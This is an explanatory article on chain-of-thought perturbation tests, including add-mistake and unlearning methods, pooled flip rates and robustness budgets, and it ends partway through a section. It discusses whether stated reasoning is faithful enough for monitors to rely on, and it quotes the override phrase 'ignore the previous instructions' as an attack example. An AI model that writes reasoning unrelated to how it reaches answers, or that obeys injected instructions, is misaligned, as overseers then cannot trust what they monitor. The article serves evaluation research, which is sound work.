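# Measuring perturbation strength to compare input and chain-of-thought perturbations in language model evaluation

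## What do tests that alter a question or a chain of thought measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This written reasoning is called the chain of thought (CoT). The steps can read like a sensible explanation of the answer even when they had little to do with it. One way to check is to perturb, or deliberately change, a text that the model reads and see whether the answer changes too. An input perturbation alters the question, while a CoT perturbation alters only the written reasoning. A changed answer is called a flip, and the flip rate is the share of perturbed cases that flip.

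Researchers have used flip rates as evidence about two properties, self-consistency and faithfulness. Self-consistency is the extent to which a model's behaviour agrees with the reasoning it states. (The same word names an unrelated decoding method, a majority vote over sampled answers.) Faithfulness is the extent to which the stated reasoning reflects the process inside the model that produced the answer. Both are hard to infer from a flip rate alone, partly because only some changes to a text should alter the answer. Interpreting a flip rate also requires a measure of perturbation strength, which Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) rate from 0 to 3 in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*.

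Evaluators care whether written reasoning affects a model's answers because they hope to use that reasoning for oversight. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) points out that a monitor that reads the chain of thought is informative only if the chain shapes the output. The question also matters for security, because deployed models increasingly take in reasoning they did not write, such as tool results, retrieved documents or another AI agent's notes, and a wrong step from outside matters only if it can change the answer.

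### A changed question and a changed chain

In one example from Le and colleagues, a student has a litre of feathers and a litre of iron nails, and the model must pick the statement that best compares their masses. In its chain of thought, the model reasons that the volumes are equal, that mass is density times volume, and that feathers are much less dense, so it picks the option that the feathers have less mass. The input perturbation then changes one litre of nails to two. The volumes are no longer equal, but the density argument still holds and the difference in mass is larger. The model nevertheless switches to the option that the feathers have the greater mass. This conflict between its new answer and its earlier reasoning shows a lack of self-consistency.

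In the CoT perturbation example, the original chain has three steps: sandals are for warm weather; snow is cold and can be slippery; wearing sandals in snow can leave the feet cold and wet. A language model other than the one being tested rewrites the middle step with an error, so that it describes snow as warm and sticky instead of cold and slippery. The other two steps stay the same. The tested model then reads the altered chain and answers again.

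It is not obvious what a self-consistent model should do here. The new sentence reverses a basic fact when read alone, but it disrupts the reasoning less within the chain, because the wearer's feet still get cold and wet in the next step.

### When the answer ought to change

A model's answer should stay the same when an edit leaves the reasoning intact, as a paraphrase does, and should switch to a different option when the edit overturns the reasoning and supports that option. Le and colleagues call these two properties robust and responsive self-consistency. Whether a changed answer is good or bad therefore depends on the size of the edit that caused it.

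| | Answer stays | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| The change leaves the reasoning standing | Expected | Failure of robust self-consistency |
| The change overturns the reasoning and supports another option | Failure of responsive self-consistency | Expected |

The feathers and nails example belongs in the top right cell. Changes that weaken an argument without supporting a different conclusion fall between the two rows, and neither expectation is firm for them.

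A paraphrase can keep every claim in a chain of thought and still remove something the model relies on. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model reword the opening of each chain without being shown the question, and accuracy barely changed on almost all their tasks. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, paraphrased the chains of newer models trained specifically to reason at length, and accuracy fell. They had compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning survived. The paraphrases tended to lose expressions of doubt ("wait", "let me check"), which these models appear to use as a cue to recheck their work.

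### The add-mistake test

The most widely copied CoT perturbation is the add-mistake test, in which another model rewrites a reasoning step to contain an error. Lanham and colleagues introduced it to test for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after the conclusion is settled.

1. The tested model reads a multiple-choice question and writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences. Chains averaged four sentences, and the researchers collected 100 per question.
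2. A second model, without the tested model's training as an assistant, writes a mistaken version of one sentence.
3. The researchers keep the chain up to that point, insert the mistaken sentence and discard everything after it.
4. The tested model continues the chain from the mistake.
5. The researchers ask for the single most likely answer and compare it with the original one.

In Lanham and colleagues' worked example, an algebra problem, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two percentages to get the correct answer, 7.2%. The inserted mistake changes 24% to 20%. The model continues from there, calculates 6%, and chooses 4.67% because 6% is not an option. Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The inserted mistake still changed the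 answer, through steps that the model wrote itself. The inserted mistakes varied in quality, and the researchers informally estimated that at least 80% were plausible.

They summarised the results with a figure called the area over the curve (AOC). For chains of a given length, they plotted how far into the chain the mistake came against how often the final answer still matched the original. The AOC is the area between that curve and the line of perfect matching. To get one number for a task, they averaged over chain lengths, weighting each length by its share of the chains. With both axes running from 0 to 1,

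$$\text{AOC} = \sum_{L} w_L \left(1 - \int_0^1 m_L(x)\,dx\right)$$

where *m*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) is the matching rate for chains of *L* steps with the mistake at position *x*, and *w*<sub>L</sub> is the share of chains that have *L* steps. An AOC of 0 means that the mistake never changes the answer, wherever it falls. An AOC of 0.5 means roughly that it changes the answer half the time, averaged over positions.

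| Task | AOC, add-mistake | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
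| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The ends of the table suggest that a mistake in the chain does more harm when the model needs the chain to answer correctly. On ARC Easy the model was right 96% of the time without written reasoning, so it had little need of the chain, whereas on AQuA it did need it. LogiQA fits this explanation less well, because its chains added only about one percentage point of accuracy but had the second-highest AOC. In a related comparison of answers with and without a chain, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, which led Lanham and colleagues to suggest that more capable models rely less on what they write.

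These numbers are dated, since they come from one 175-billion-parameter assistant of 2023 that wrote chains of a few sentences. Von Recum and colleagues ran a similar procedure on nine open-weight reasoning models, using only problems that all the models could solve. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts and noise at five points in each chain and let the model continue eight times. In most conditions, a majority of the eight continuations almost always reached the right answer. Larger models generally recovered better, and early disruptions did more harm than late ones.

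That recovery complicates the original reading of the test, which in 2023 took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was ignoring its chain. A model that reads its chain closely, catches the error and repairs it also ends up with an unchanged answer. Jia and Mu tried to separate these two cases by sorting 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, all of which started from a correct answer. In 45% the model carried on as if the error were not there (silent bypass), in 27% it noticed and corrected the error, and in 28% it followed the error to a wrong answer. Only the last figure is firm, because it is easy to establish whether an answer flipped. The split between the other two depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that did the sorting. When Jia and Mu reworded those instructions, the share of unflipped cases labelled as silent bypass ranged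 from 4% to 89%.

Later work often uses another variant of the add-mistake test, without the regeneration. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites one step to contain a mistake. The rewritten step replaces the original, the other steps stay the same, and the tested model reads the whole altered chain and gives an answer letter. The procedure repeats for each step, so a five-step chain yields five altered chains, each with one mistake. The sandals chain comes from this dataset.

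Replacing one step and keeping the rest takes less compute and is more controlled, since the only new text is the mistake. But the mistake is also less likely to change the answer, because the later steps still support the original one. If the model regenerates those steps instead, the error can spread into all of them, as the 20% did in the television problem. When designing their paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues noticed that the last steps of a chain almost always state the answer, so a model that sees them will tend to repeat it. An altered chain whose final step is intact has the same problem.

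Jia and Mu have a different objection to asking for the answer in a separate turn. They prefer forced continuation because a separate turn lets the model go back to the question and solve it afresh. Forced continuation seems to reduce this problem rather than eliminate it, because the model can still read the question as it continues. In their results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model bypassed the error in 94.5% of continuations. Flip rates from the two variants are still not interchangeable.

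### Why a flip test cannot establish faithfulness

If a model keeps its answer when the text is paraphrased and changes it when the reasoning is overturned, that is good evidence that its answers depend on the text in the way the reasoning implies. It does not establish that the chain of thought describes how the model works. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind compare outputs with outputs and do not examine the computation in between. A model could use one internal process to produce answers and another to produce explanations, and the answers and explanations could still be consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

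CoT perturbations can make a faithful chain, one that describes the model's reasoning, look unfaithful, or the reverse. Editing a chain removes a fact from the text but not from the model's parameters, the learned numbers that store what it knows. A model that has read "snow is warm" still has ample information that snow is cold. As Tutek and colleagues point out, it may restore the missing fact and keep its answer even if the original step did describe its reasoning. A planted mistake may also pull the model towards the text in front of it and away from the reasoning it would otherwise have used. If the answer then changes, that is evidence that the model deferred to the prompt. Tutek and colleagues therefore say that such tests measure contextual faithfulness, also called self-consistency, which is the dependence of the answer on the written chain. Lanham and colleagues had no independent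 view of the model's internal reasoning, so they offered each test only as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

The various faithfulness tests do not even roughly agree, which suggests that they do not all measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got differing verdicts. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a popular test that plants a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and counts a chain as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the chain does not mention it. At least 80% of chains failed. They then replaced the failed chains with three dots. In one setting, 60% of the answers changed, so by this second test those chains had carried other influences on the answer, even though they left out the hint.

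A model might also recognise that a chain has been tampered with and behave differently because of it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open reasoning models and found that the models detected changes only modestly better than chance, even when warned that the chain might have been altered. This is only partly reassuring, because the edits were deletions, paraphrases, irrelevant insertions and swaps with another model's chain, not planted mistakes of the kind the add-mistake test uses. The researchers also could not study the leading proprietary models, whose interfaces do not let outsiders write the beginning of a chain.

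Measuring faithfulness more directly means intervening inside the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) alters internal activations to push the model towards a known target answer, and runs a standard text-editing test on the same items to measure the gap between the two methods. Such work requires access to the model's internals, whereas a flip test requires only supplying text and reading the answer, which is a large part of why evaluators still use it.

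## Why can flip rates mislead when the size of the change is unknown?

Most flip tests produce a single percentage, the pooled flip rate, which covers all perturbations regardless of strength. It depends on how the tested model responds to edits of each size and on how many edits of each size the evaluators happened to produce. Evaluators can't separate these two influences unless they measure the sizes of the edits.

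### The arithmetic of a pooled flip rate

Suppose that every perturbation has a known strength *s*, from 0 (the reasoning still stands) to 3 (the edit clearly supports a different answer). FR(*s*) is the flip rate among perturbations of strength *s* only, and *q*<sub>s</sub> is the share of the test's perturbations that have that strength. Then

$$\text{pooled flip rate} = \sum_{s=0}^{3} q_s \times \text{FR}(s)$$

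In the invented example below, two tests edit the same model's chain of thought. The model's flip rate at each edit strength is the same in both tests, but one test contains mostly weak edits and the other mostly strong ones.

| Strength | FR(*s*) | Share of edits, mostly weak test | Share of edits, mostly strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
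| 3 | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| **Pooled flip rate** | | **22.5%** | **47.5%** |

In the mostly weak test, the four strengths contribute 2, 4.5, 8 and 8 percentage points, for a pooled flip rate of 22.5%. In the mostly strong test, they contribute 0.5, 3, 12 and 32 points, for a pooled rate of 47.5%. An evaluator who saw only the pooled rates might conclude that the model had become twice as sensitive to its reasoning, although the model had not changed. Depending on the mix of strengths, this model's pooled rate could be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

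The mix of strengths can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that edits to the question flip this model's answer 10%, 20%, 50% and 85% of the time, from the weakest edits to the strongest, and that each rate is higher than the rate for chain edits of the same strength. If the question edits are mostly weak, in the proportions above, their pooled flip rate is 28.5%. The pooled rate for mostly strong chain edits is 47.5%, so the chain appears to matter more to the model, even though question edits flip the answer more often at every strength. With the mostly strong mix, the question edits' pooled rate would be 54%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

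A pooled flip rate also doesn't show whether the model changed its answer in the right cases. A model that changed its answer 22.5% of the time at every strength, regardless of the edits' content, would have the same 22.5% flip rate in the mostly weak test as the model in the table.

Le and colleagues worry that an evaluator who unknowingly uses weak edits may blame a model for keeping an answer it had no reason to change, and that a comparison between types of perturbation may really compare their strengths. They also doubt that the mistakes Lanham and colleagues inserted were equally strong in every task. A wrong number in an algebra problem carries through every later calculation, while a wrong sentence about school science may not affect the rest of the argument. Differences in the strength of the mistakes could therefore explain some of the gap between the algebra problems (AOC 0.52)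 and the easiest science questions (0.07).

### Erasing a step compared with corrupting it

Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Tutek and colleagues as one example of an uncontrolled comparison. Tutek and colleagues compared the add-mistake test with their own method, FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), which changes the model instead of the text. FUR uses unlearning, a form of training that makes a model less likely to produce a chosen passage.

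1. The tested model writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. They train the model for five rounds to make one sentence less probable. The training targets only words that carry content, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model loses the information without losing the ability to write out reasoning. It adjusts only one set of weights in each layer, where earlier work had located stored facts.
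3. They ask the altered model for an answer directly, with no chain in the prompt.
4. They go back to the original model and repeat the procedure for the next sentence.

A question counts as flipped if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer. The researchers tested four small models on four multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and Sports. Sports had 228 questions, and the others had 230 each.

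On ARC-Challenge, erasing a step changed LLaMA-8B's answer on 39.58% of questions, while inserting a mistake changed it on 16.15%. Erasing produced more flips in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues suggested that tests on the text may therefore underestimate how faithful chains of thought are.

They had a measure of strength for the erasures. Efficacy is the proportion by which training lowered the probability of the erased step,

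$$E = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the probability, adjusted for length, that the model gives the step after reading the question and the earlier steps. An efficacy of 0% means that the training left the step as likely as before, and 100% means that the model would never write it. The researchers also tracked specificity, the share of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset that stayed the same. Trial runs with LLaMA-8B on 30 ARC-Challenge questions show what happened as they increased the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the model.

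| Learning rate | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Questions flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.000003 | 3.3 | 99.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.000005 | 13.1 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| 0.00001 | 35.2 | 97.6 | 46.7 |
| 0.00003 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
| 0.00005 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |

Efficacy correlated with the flip rate at 0.935 across all the models, datasets and learning rates in these trials. Each point averages 30 questions, so the correlation shows that harder training flips more answers, but not that the most thoroughly erased steps are the ones whose loss changes the answer. Some of the rise in flips probably comes from general damage to the model, since nearly a fifth of the answers to other questions also changed at the highest learning rate in the table.

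The trials also show how much the main comparison depends on the learning rate. The add-mistake result for this model and dataset, 16.15%, lies between the flip rates of 13.3% and 20.0% that unlearning produced at low efficacy. The sample is small, but with a low enough learning rate, inserted mistakes would probably have flipped more answers than unlearning did. The researchers sensibly chose the rate that gave the highest efficacy while keeping specificity at about 95% or more. But this made the erasures about as strong as the model could tolerate, while the strength of the mistakes depended on whatever GPT-4o-mini wrote.

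The full results, sorted here by efficacy, hint at the same problem.

| Model and dataset | Efficacy (%) | Flipped by erasing (%) | Flipped by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, StrategyQA | 18.7 | 22.22 | 49.74 |
| LLaMA-8B, Sports | 20.8 | 29.31 | 29.89 |
| LLaMA-3B, Sports | 29.3 | 64.88 | 65.48 |
| LLaMA-3B, ARC-Challenge | 30.7 | 64.41 | 31.07 |
| Phi-3, Sports | 31.1 | 53.99 | 52.15 |
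| LLaMA-3B, StrategyQA | 36.3 | 71.02 | 48.30 |
| LLaMA-3B, OpenBookQA | 36.6 | 68.60 | 45.93 |
| Phi-3, ARC-Challenge | 40.8 | 39.05 | 27.62 |
| LLaMA-8B, ARC-Challenge | 43.2 | 39.58 | 16.15 |
| LLaMA-8B, OpenBookQA | 44.1 | 44.33 | 18.04 |
| Phi-3, OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 46.15 | 38.46 |
| LLaMA-8B, StrategyQA | 48.3 | 30.65 | 32.26 |
| Mistral, Sports | 50.6 | 45.26 | 36.84 |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 65.4 | 48.19 | 30.21 |
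| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 71.5 | 40.00 | 31.58 |
| Mistral, OpenBookQA | 72.1 | 60.00 | 35.68 |

Inserted mistakes flipped more answers than erasure did in four of the sixteen combinations, including the three with the lowest efficacy. Sixteen combinations are too few to be conclusive, but we would expect this pattern if which method flips more answers depended partly on how strongly the researchers erased. Efficacy also doesn't make flip rates comparable across models. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-3B flipped on 64.41% of questions at an efficacy of 30.7%, while Mistral flipped on 40.00% at 71.5%.

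The inserted mistakes had no comparable measure. In one example, the question is whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the chain begins by saying that he is a skilled rapper but not necessarily good at maths. GPT-4o-mini changed this to say that he is a talented mathematician but not necessarily good at rapping. As in the sandals example, the rest of the chain still supports the original answer, so a model that keeps that answer may be reading the chain correctly. Le and colleagues later rated more than half of these mistakes as weak.

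Two other features of the design probably lowered the add-mistake figures. The model still saw the rest of the original chain when it answered, whereas after an erasure it saw no chain. The researchers also counted only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain. They needed this restriction to be confident that the model was using the same reasoning both times, but it favours questions the model can answer without its written reasoning, where a mistake in the text should matter least.

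In this comparison, some answers stay the same when the text contains a mistake but change when the information is erased from the model. This cannot show that models rely less on the chain of thought they read than on what they have stored, because the combination of thorough erasures and weak mistakes would produce the same results.

### Why Tutek and colleagues prefer to change the model

Tutek and colleagues' case for changing parameters does not depend on higher flip rates. Besides their concerns about restored facts and planted mistakes, they object that editing a chain tests whether it explains the answer only if the question influences the answer solely through the chain. Earlier research suggests that models rarely work this way, since they can also go straight from question to answer. An evaluator who leaves the parameters alone cannot measure how much that direct route contributes.

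If a model changes its answer after a precise erasure and keeps its other abilities, they conclude that it was using the erased information. If the answer stays the same, the erasure may have failed, the model may have had another valid line of reasoning, or the chain of thought may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat the flip rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. This interpretation depends on the erasures being precise, which is hard to guarantee when a question counts as flipped if any one of about eight erasures changes its answer. For LLaMA-8B on ARC-Challenge, an average erasure changed 1.7% of the answers to other questions, so incidental damage alone might flip up to about 13% of questions over eight erasures.

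The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini whether the chains of thought a model wrote before and after a successful erasure supported different answers. GPT-4o-mini judged that they did in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, which suggests that erasing a step usually changed the model's reasoning as well as the letter it chose.

In a small user study, fifteen volunteers rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer, across 100 examples. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much erasing the step lowered the answer's probability. The steps that look important to a reader are often not the ones that affect the model's answer, so an edit can look strong to a reader without changing anything the model was using.

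### Two studies that seem to disagree

Studies that don't measure perturbation strength are also hard to compare. In 2026, two groups altered chains of thought partway through and let models continue, and their results give opposite impressions.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem, either intact or altered, and asked them to finish it. They altered the solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each, and compared accuracy.

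| Alteration | Average drop in accuracy (points) | Largest drop for one model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| An equation has the wrong result | 18.0 | 58 |
| A quantity switches units partway through | 8.6 | 33 |
| A note says the problem's author believes a false equation | 2.8 | 17 |
| Steps are missing and the text asks for the answer | 2.2 | 15 |
| Irrelevant remarks interrupt the solution | 0.4 | 6 |

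They concluded that models cannot reliably catch arithmetic errors in reasoning supplied to them, and that anyone who chains models together for mathematical work needs an external check on the numbers. (A fall in accuracy is not quite a flip rate, since it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, but almost all the answers here were right to begin with.)

Von Recum and colleagues, by contrast, found the near-complete recovery described earlier. They tested models on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, continued each mathematics problem eight times after a wrong step, and on about 99% of problems most of those continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so on 82% of problems when the wrong step came early and 93% when it came late. On the logic problems,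 the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, letting the model reason in between. QwQ-32B solved 99.1% after five wrong steps, while the smallest model fell from 63.4% after one to 45.6% after five. Even some large models did not always recover. EXAONE-Deep-32B coped with wrong steps almost perfectly, but it solved only 48.7% of the mathematics problems when its reasoning switched early on to an unrelated topic.

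Much of the disagreement disappears once the models are separated by size. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the five smallest models each lost between 25 and 58 points when given a wrong equation, while the other eight lost 3.9 points on average. The 18-point average also pools models of different sizes, and it would have been much lower with fewer small models in the sample.

Model size does not fully explain how models respond to inserted errors. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96% to 61% after a wrong equation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the same size but was trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 91% after a wrong step. Training in long reasoning is a plausible explanation, but the inserted errors may also have differed in strength, which neither group measured.

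Von Recum and colleagues sorted their alterations by expected impact into benign, neutral and adversarial, but the results do not follow that order. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 81.3% of the mathematics problems when the researchers paraphrased the first tenth of the chain, a benign change, and 98.8% when they added a wrong step at the same point. They checked the paraphrases but do not describe checking that the wrong steps were wrong.

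Their own illustration of a wrong step shows why a check would help. The problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is written in front of it. In the supposedly wrong step, the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true, since the number is 64 and 564 is 12 less than 576. We can't tell from one example how common such failures are, but each failure makes recovery look easier than it is.

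The errors in *Fragile Thoughts* vary widely in size. In one problem, the altered solution says that 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini carries the 54 through to a wrong answer. In another, it says that 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash points out and corrects the mistake. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal present these cases as evidence that the models handle errors differently. That may be true, but a sum off by two is much easier to miss than a subtraction that more than doubles the starting number. The irrelevant remarks may have been harmless because the solution around them was complete. In the example given, the altered text states the correct answer.

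A control condition helps to isolate the effect of an error. Von Recum and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B on mathematics problems it had originally solved. With an early wrong step inserted, the model solved 91.7% of them, an apparent loss of about 8 points. With a correct step written by another model inserted at the same point, it solved 93.3%, so most of the apparent loss was not due to the error. The intact solutions in *Fragile Thoughts* also serve as a control.

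The studies also score answers differently. Von Recum and colleagues mainly report the majority result, which can hide a lot of damage. If an error ruined one continuation in five at random, the majority would still be right about 94% of the time. *Fragile Thoughts* uses the accuracy of individual completions, which would show the full 20-point loss.

The reasoning models also continued their own chains, while the models in *Fragile Thoughts* continued a reference solution, but this difference probably explains little. When von Recum and colleagues swapped models after the alteration, QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems from the smallest model's chains and 99.3% from its own. The smallest model succeeded on 67.1% from QwQ-32B's chains and 65.3% from its own. However, all of these chains came from reasoning models and were much longer than the GSM8K solutions.

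How much room a model has to reconsider seems more important. Reasoning models tend to go on at length after an interruption, and for eight of the nine, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer. A flip rate misses this effect whenever the model gets back to the right answer. The models in *Fragile Thoughts* could also keep reasoning, but some went straight to an answer. For example, Ministral 3B answered 4 after a note claimed that the problem's author thought 14 − 12 = 4. In Tutek and colleagues' version of the add-mistake test, the model has to give an answer letter immediately, so it cannot write out a correction. The same error could therefore produce quite different flip rates in the three experiments.

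## How have researchers put different perturbations on a common scale?

Researchers faced the problem of comparing unlike changes before chain-of-thought testing, when they studied adversarial examples. These are images or texts altered to make a model err, usually in a way that wouldn't change a person's answer. Researchers tried to make the alterations comparable by limiting their distance from the original, by choosing sizes that reduce a model's performance equally, and by asking people whether the meaning had changed.

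### A budget of allowed change

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines a budget for changes to text. The evaluator picks a measure of distance *d* and a limit ε, and allows every altered text *x*′ in the set

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\}$$

A robust model keeps behaving correctly on the texts in this set. Researchers commonly use three distances, with the typical limits shown below. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model processes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings.

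| Distance | What it measures | Typical ε | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | Positions at which the tokens differ, for texts of equal length | 1–5 | Substituted tokens |
| Levenshtein | Fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other | 1–10 | Typos, short insertions |
| Semantic | One minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings | 0.05–0.2 | Paraphrases |

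The choice of distance decides which changes count as small. Suppose that a chain of thought contains the sentence "24% of those people own at least four", as in the television problem. One edit changes 24% to 20%, which leads to a different answer. Another edit rewords the sentence as "Of those people, 24% own four or more", which leaves the argument intact. Treating each word as a token and ignoring capitals and punctuation gives these distances:

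| Edit | Hamming | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1 | 1 |
| Rewording | 7 | 5 |

A Hamming limit of 5 allows the edit that changes the answer but excludes the harmless rewording. A Levenshtein limit of 10 allows both. Semantic distance should be small for the rewording, but its values depend on which model computes the embeddings. Maloyan therefore advises researchers to use the same embedding model throughout a comparison, or to check whether their results hold with another.

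A budget is also only an upper limit, so two edits within it may differ greatly in size. It does not help an evaluator compare the size of an edit to a question with the size of an edit to a chain of thought. Three altered words are a larger share of a one-sentence question than of a ten-sentence chain, and neither the number nor the share shows whether the argument still holds. Some attacks do not need to be small. An instruction such as "ignore the previous instructions" works because models follow instructions, regardless of how many tokens it adds.

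Images have a more natural measure of perturbation size, since pixels are already numbers, but budgets are a problem there too. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, point out that most researchers measure distance after converting the image to the model's input scale, which runs from 0 to 1 for most models but from −1 to 1 or −3 to 3 for others. A distance of 0.5 on the −1 to 1 scale is therefore half as large a change to the picture as on the 0 to 1 scale, and on the −3 to 3 scale it is a sixth as large. They also object that many benchmarks report an attack's success at a single, arbitrary budget.

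### Matching the damage done to a model

Distances are even less helpful for comparing different kinds of perturbation. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues compared eight attacks on image classifiers. One of them, L∞, changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Others warp the image (Elastic), add patterned noise (Gabor) or simulate fog or snow. Each attack has its own size setting, and these settings can't be compared directly across attacks. The sizes they used ran from 1 to 32 for L∞, from 0.25 to 16 for warping and from 128 to 8,192 for fog. The results also depended heavily on the sizes chosen. A model they had trained to withstand one kind of pixel change seemed to withstand warping as well, until they tried larger warps.

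To put the attacks on a common scale, they used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images and becomes harder to fool. They defined an attack's strength at a given size by the best accuracy a model could achieve against it after being trained on it. The lower this accuracy, the stronger the attack. They then chose sizes for each attack as follows.

1. They set the minimum at the largest size that left a trained model within 3 points of 87%, the accuracy of an ordinary model on unaltered images.
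2. They set the maximum at the smallest size that either pushed a trained model's accuracy below 25% or produced images that confused people.
3. They doubled the size repeatedly from the minimum to the maximum and found the best trained accuracy at each step.
4. They kept the six sizes whose accuracies were closest, in total, to those of the L∞ attack.

For Gabor noise, this meant choosing six of ten sizes between 6.25 and 3,200. The results for four of the attacks show how well the matching worked.

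| Best trained accuracy (%) | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |

Gabor noise matches L∞ closely, but fog does not. At the largest size, trained models still classified 64.7% of foggy images correctly, against 12.9% for L∞, probably because thicker fog would have hidden the object from people too. To allow for the remaining differences, Kang and colleagues divide a tested model's accuracy by that of the specially trained models,

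$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the tested model's accuracy against attack *A* at size ε<sub>k</sub> and ATA is the best trained accuracy. A score of 100 means that the model does as well overall as models trained against that very attack.

The common scale revealed a trade-off between robustness to L∞ attacks and robustness to other attacks. A model trained on L∞ attacks of size 4 scored 72.1 against L∞ and averaged 42.3 against six other attacks. Training at size 32 raised the L∞ score to 88.1 but lowered the average to 31.8, a drop that a benchmark with only L∞ attacks would not have shown.

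Maho and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They fix the loss of accuracy and measure how much distortion causes it. Distortion *D* is the root mean square change in pixel values, on the 0–255 scale of the image itself. For each of 1,000 images, an attack searches for the smallest distortion that produces a mistake, which gives the accuracy η(*D*) that the model retains at each distortion. They found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially, so they could borrow the idea of a half-life from physics:

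$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

The half-distortion *D*<sub>1/2</sub> is the distortion that halves a model's initial accuracy. Because it is relative to that accuracy, it can be used to compare models with different initial accuracies. Researchers calculated it separately for a white-box attack, which uses the model's internal gradients, and a black-box attack, which uses only its predictions. Two versions of the ResNet50 network gave very different results.

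| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Half-distortion, white box | Half-distortion, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 (torchvision) | 77.9 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 60.8 | 2.56 | 9.88 |

By these figures, a black-box distortion must be about 28 times as large as a white-box one to do the same damage to the standard network, but only about four times as large for the adversarially trained network. This is a problem for any scale based on effect, because a conversion factor between two attacks that is right for one model can be badly wrong for another.

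### Why the tested model cannot set the scale

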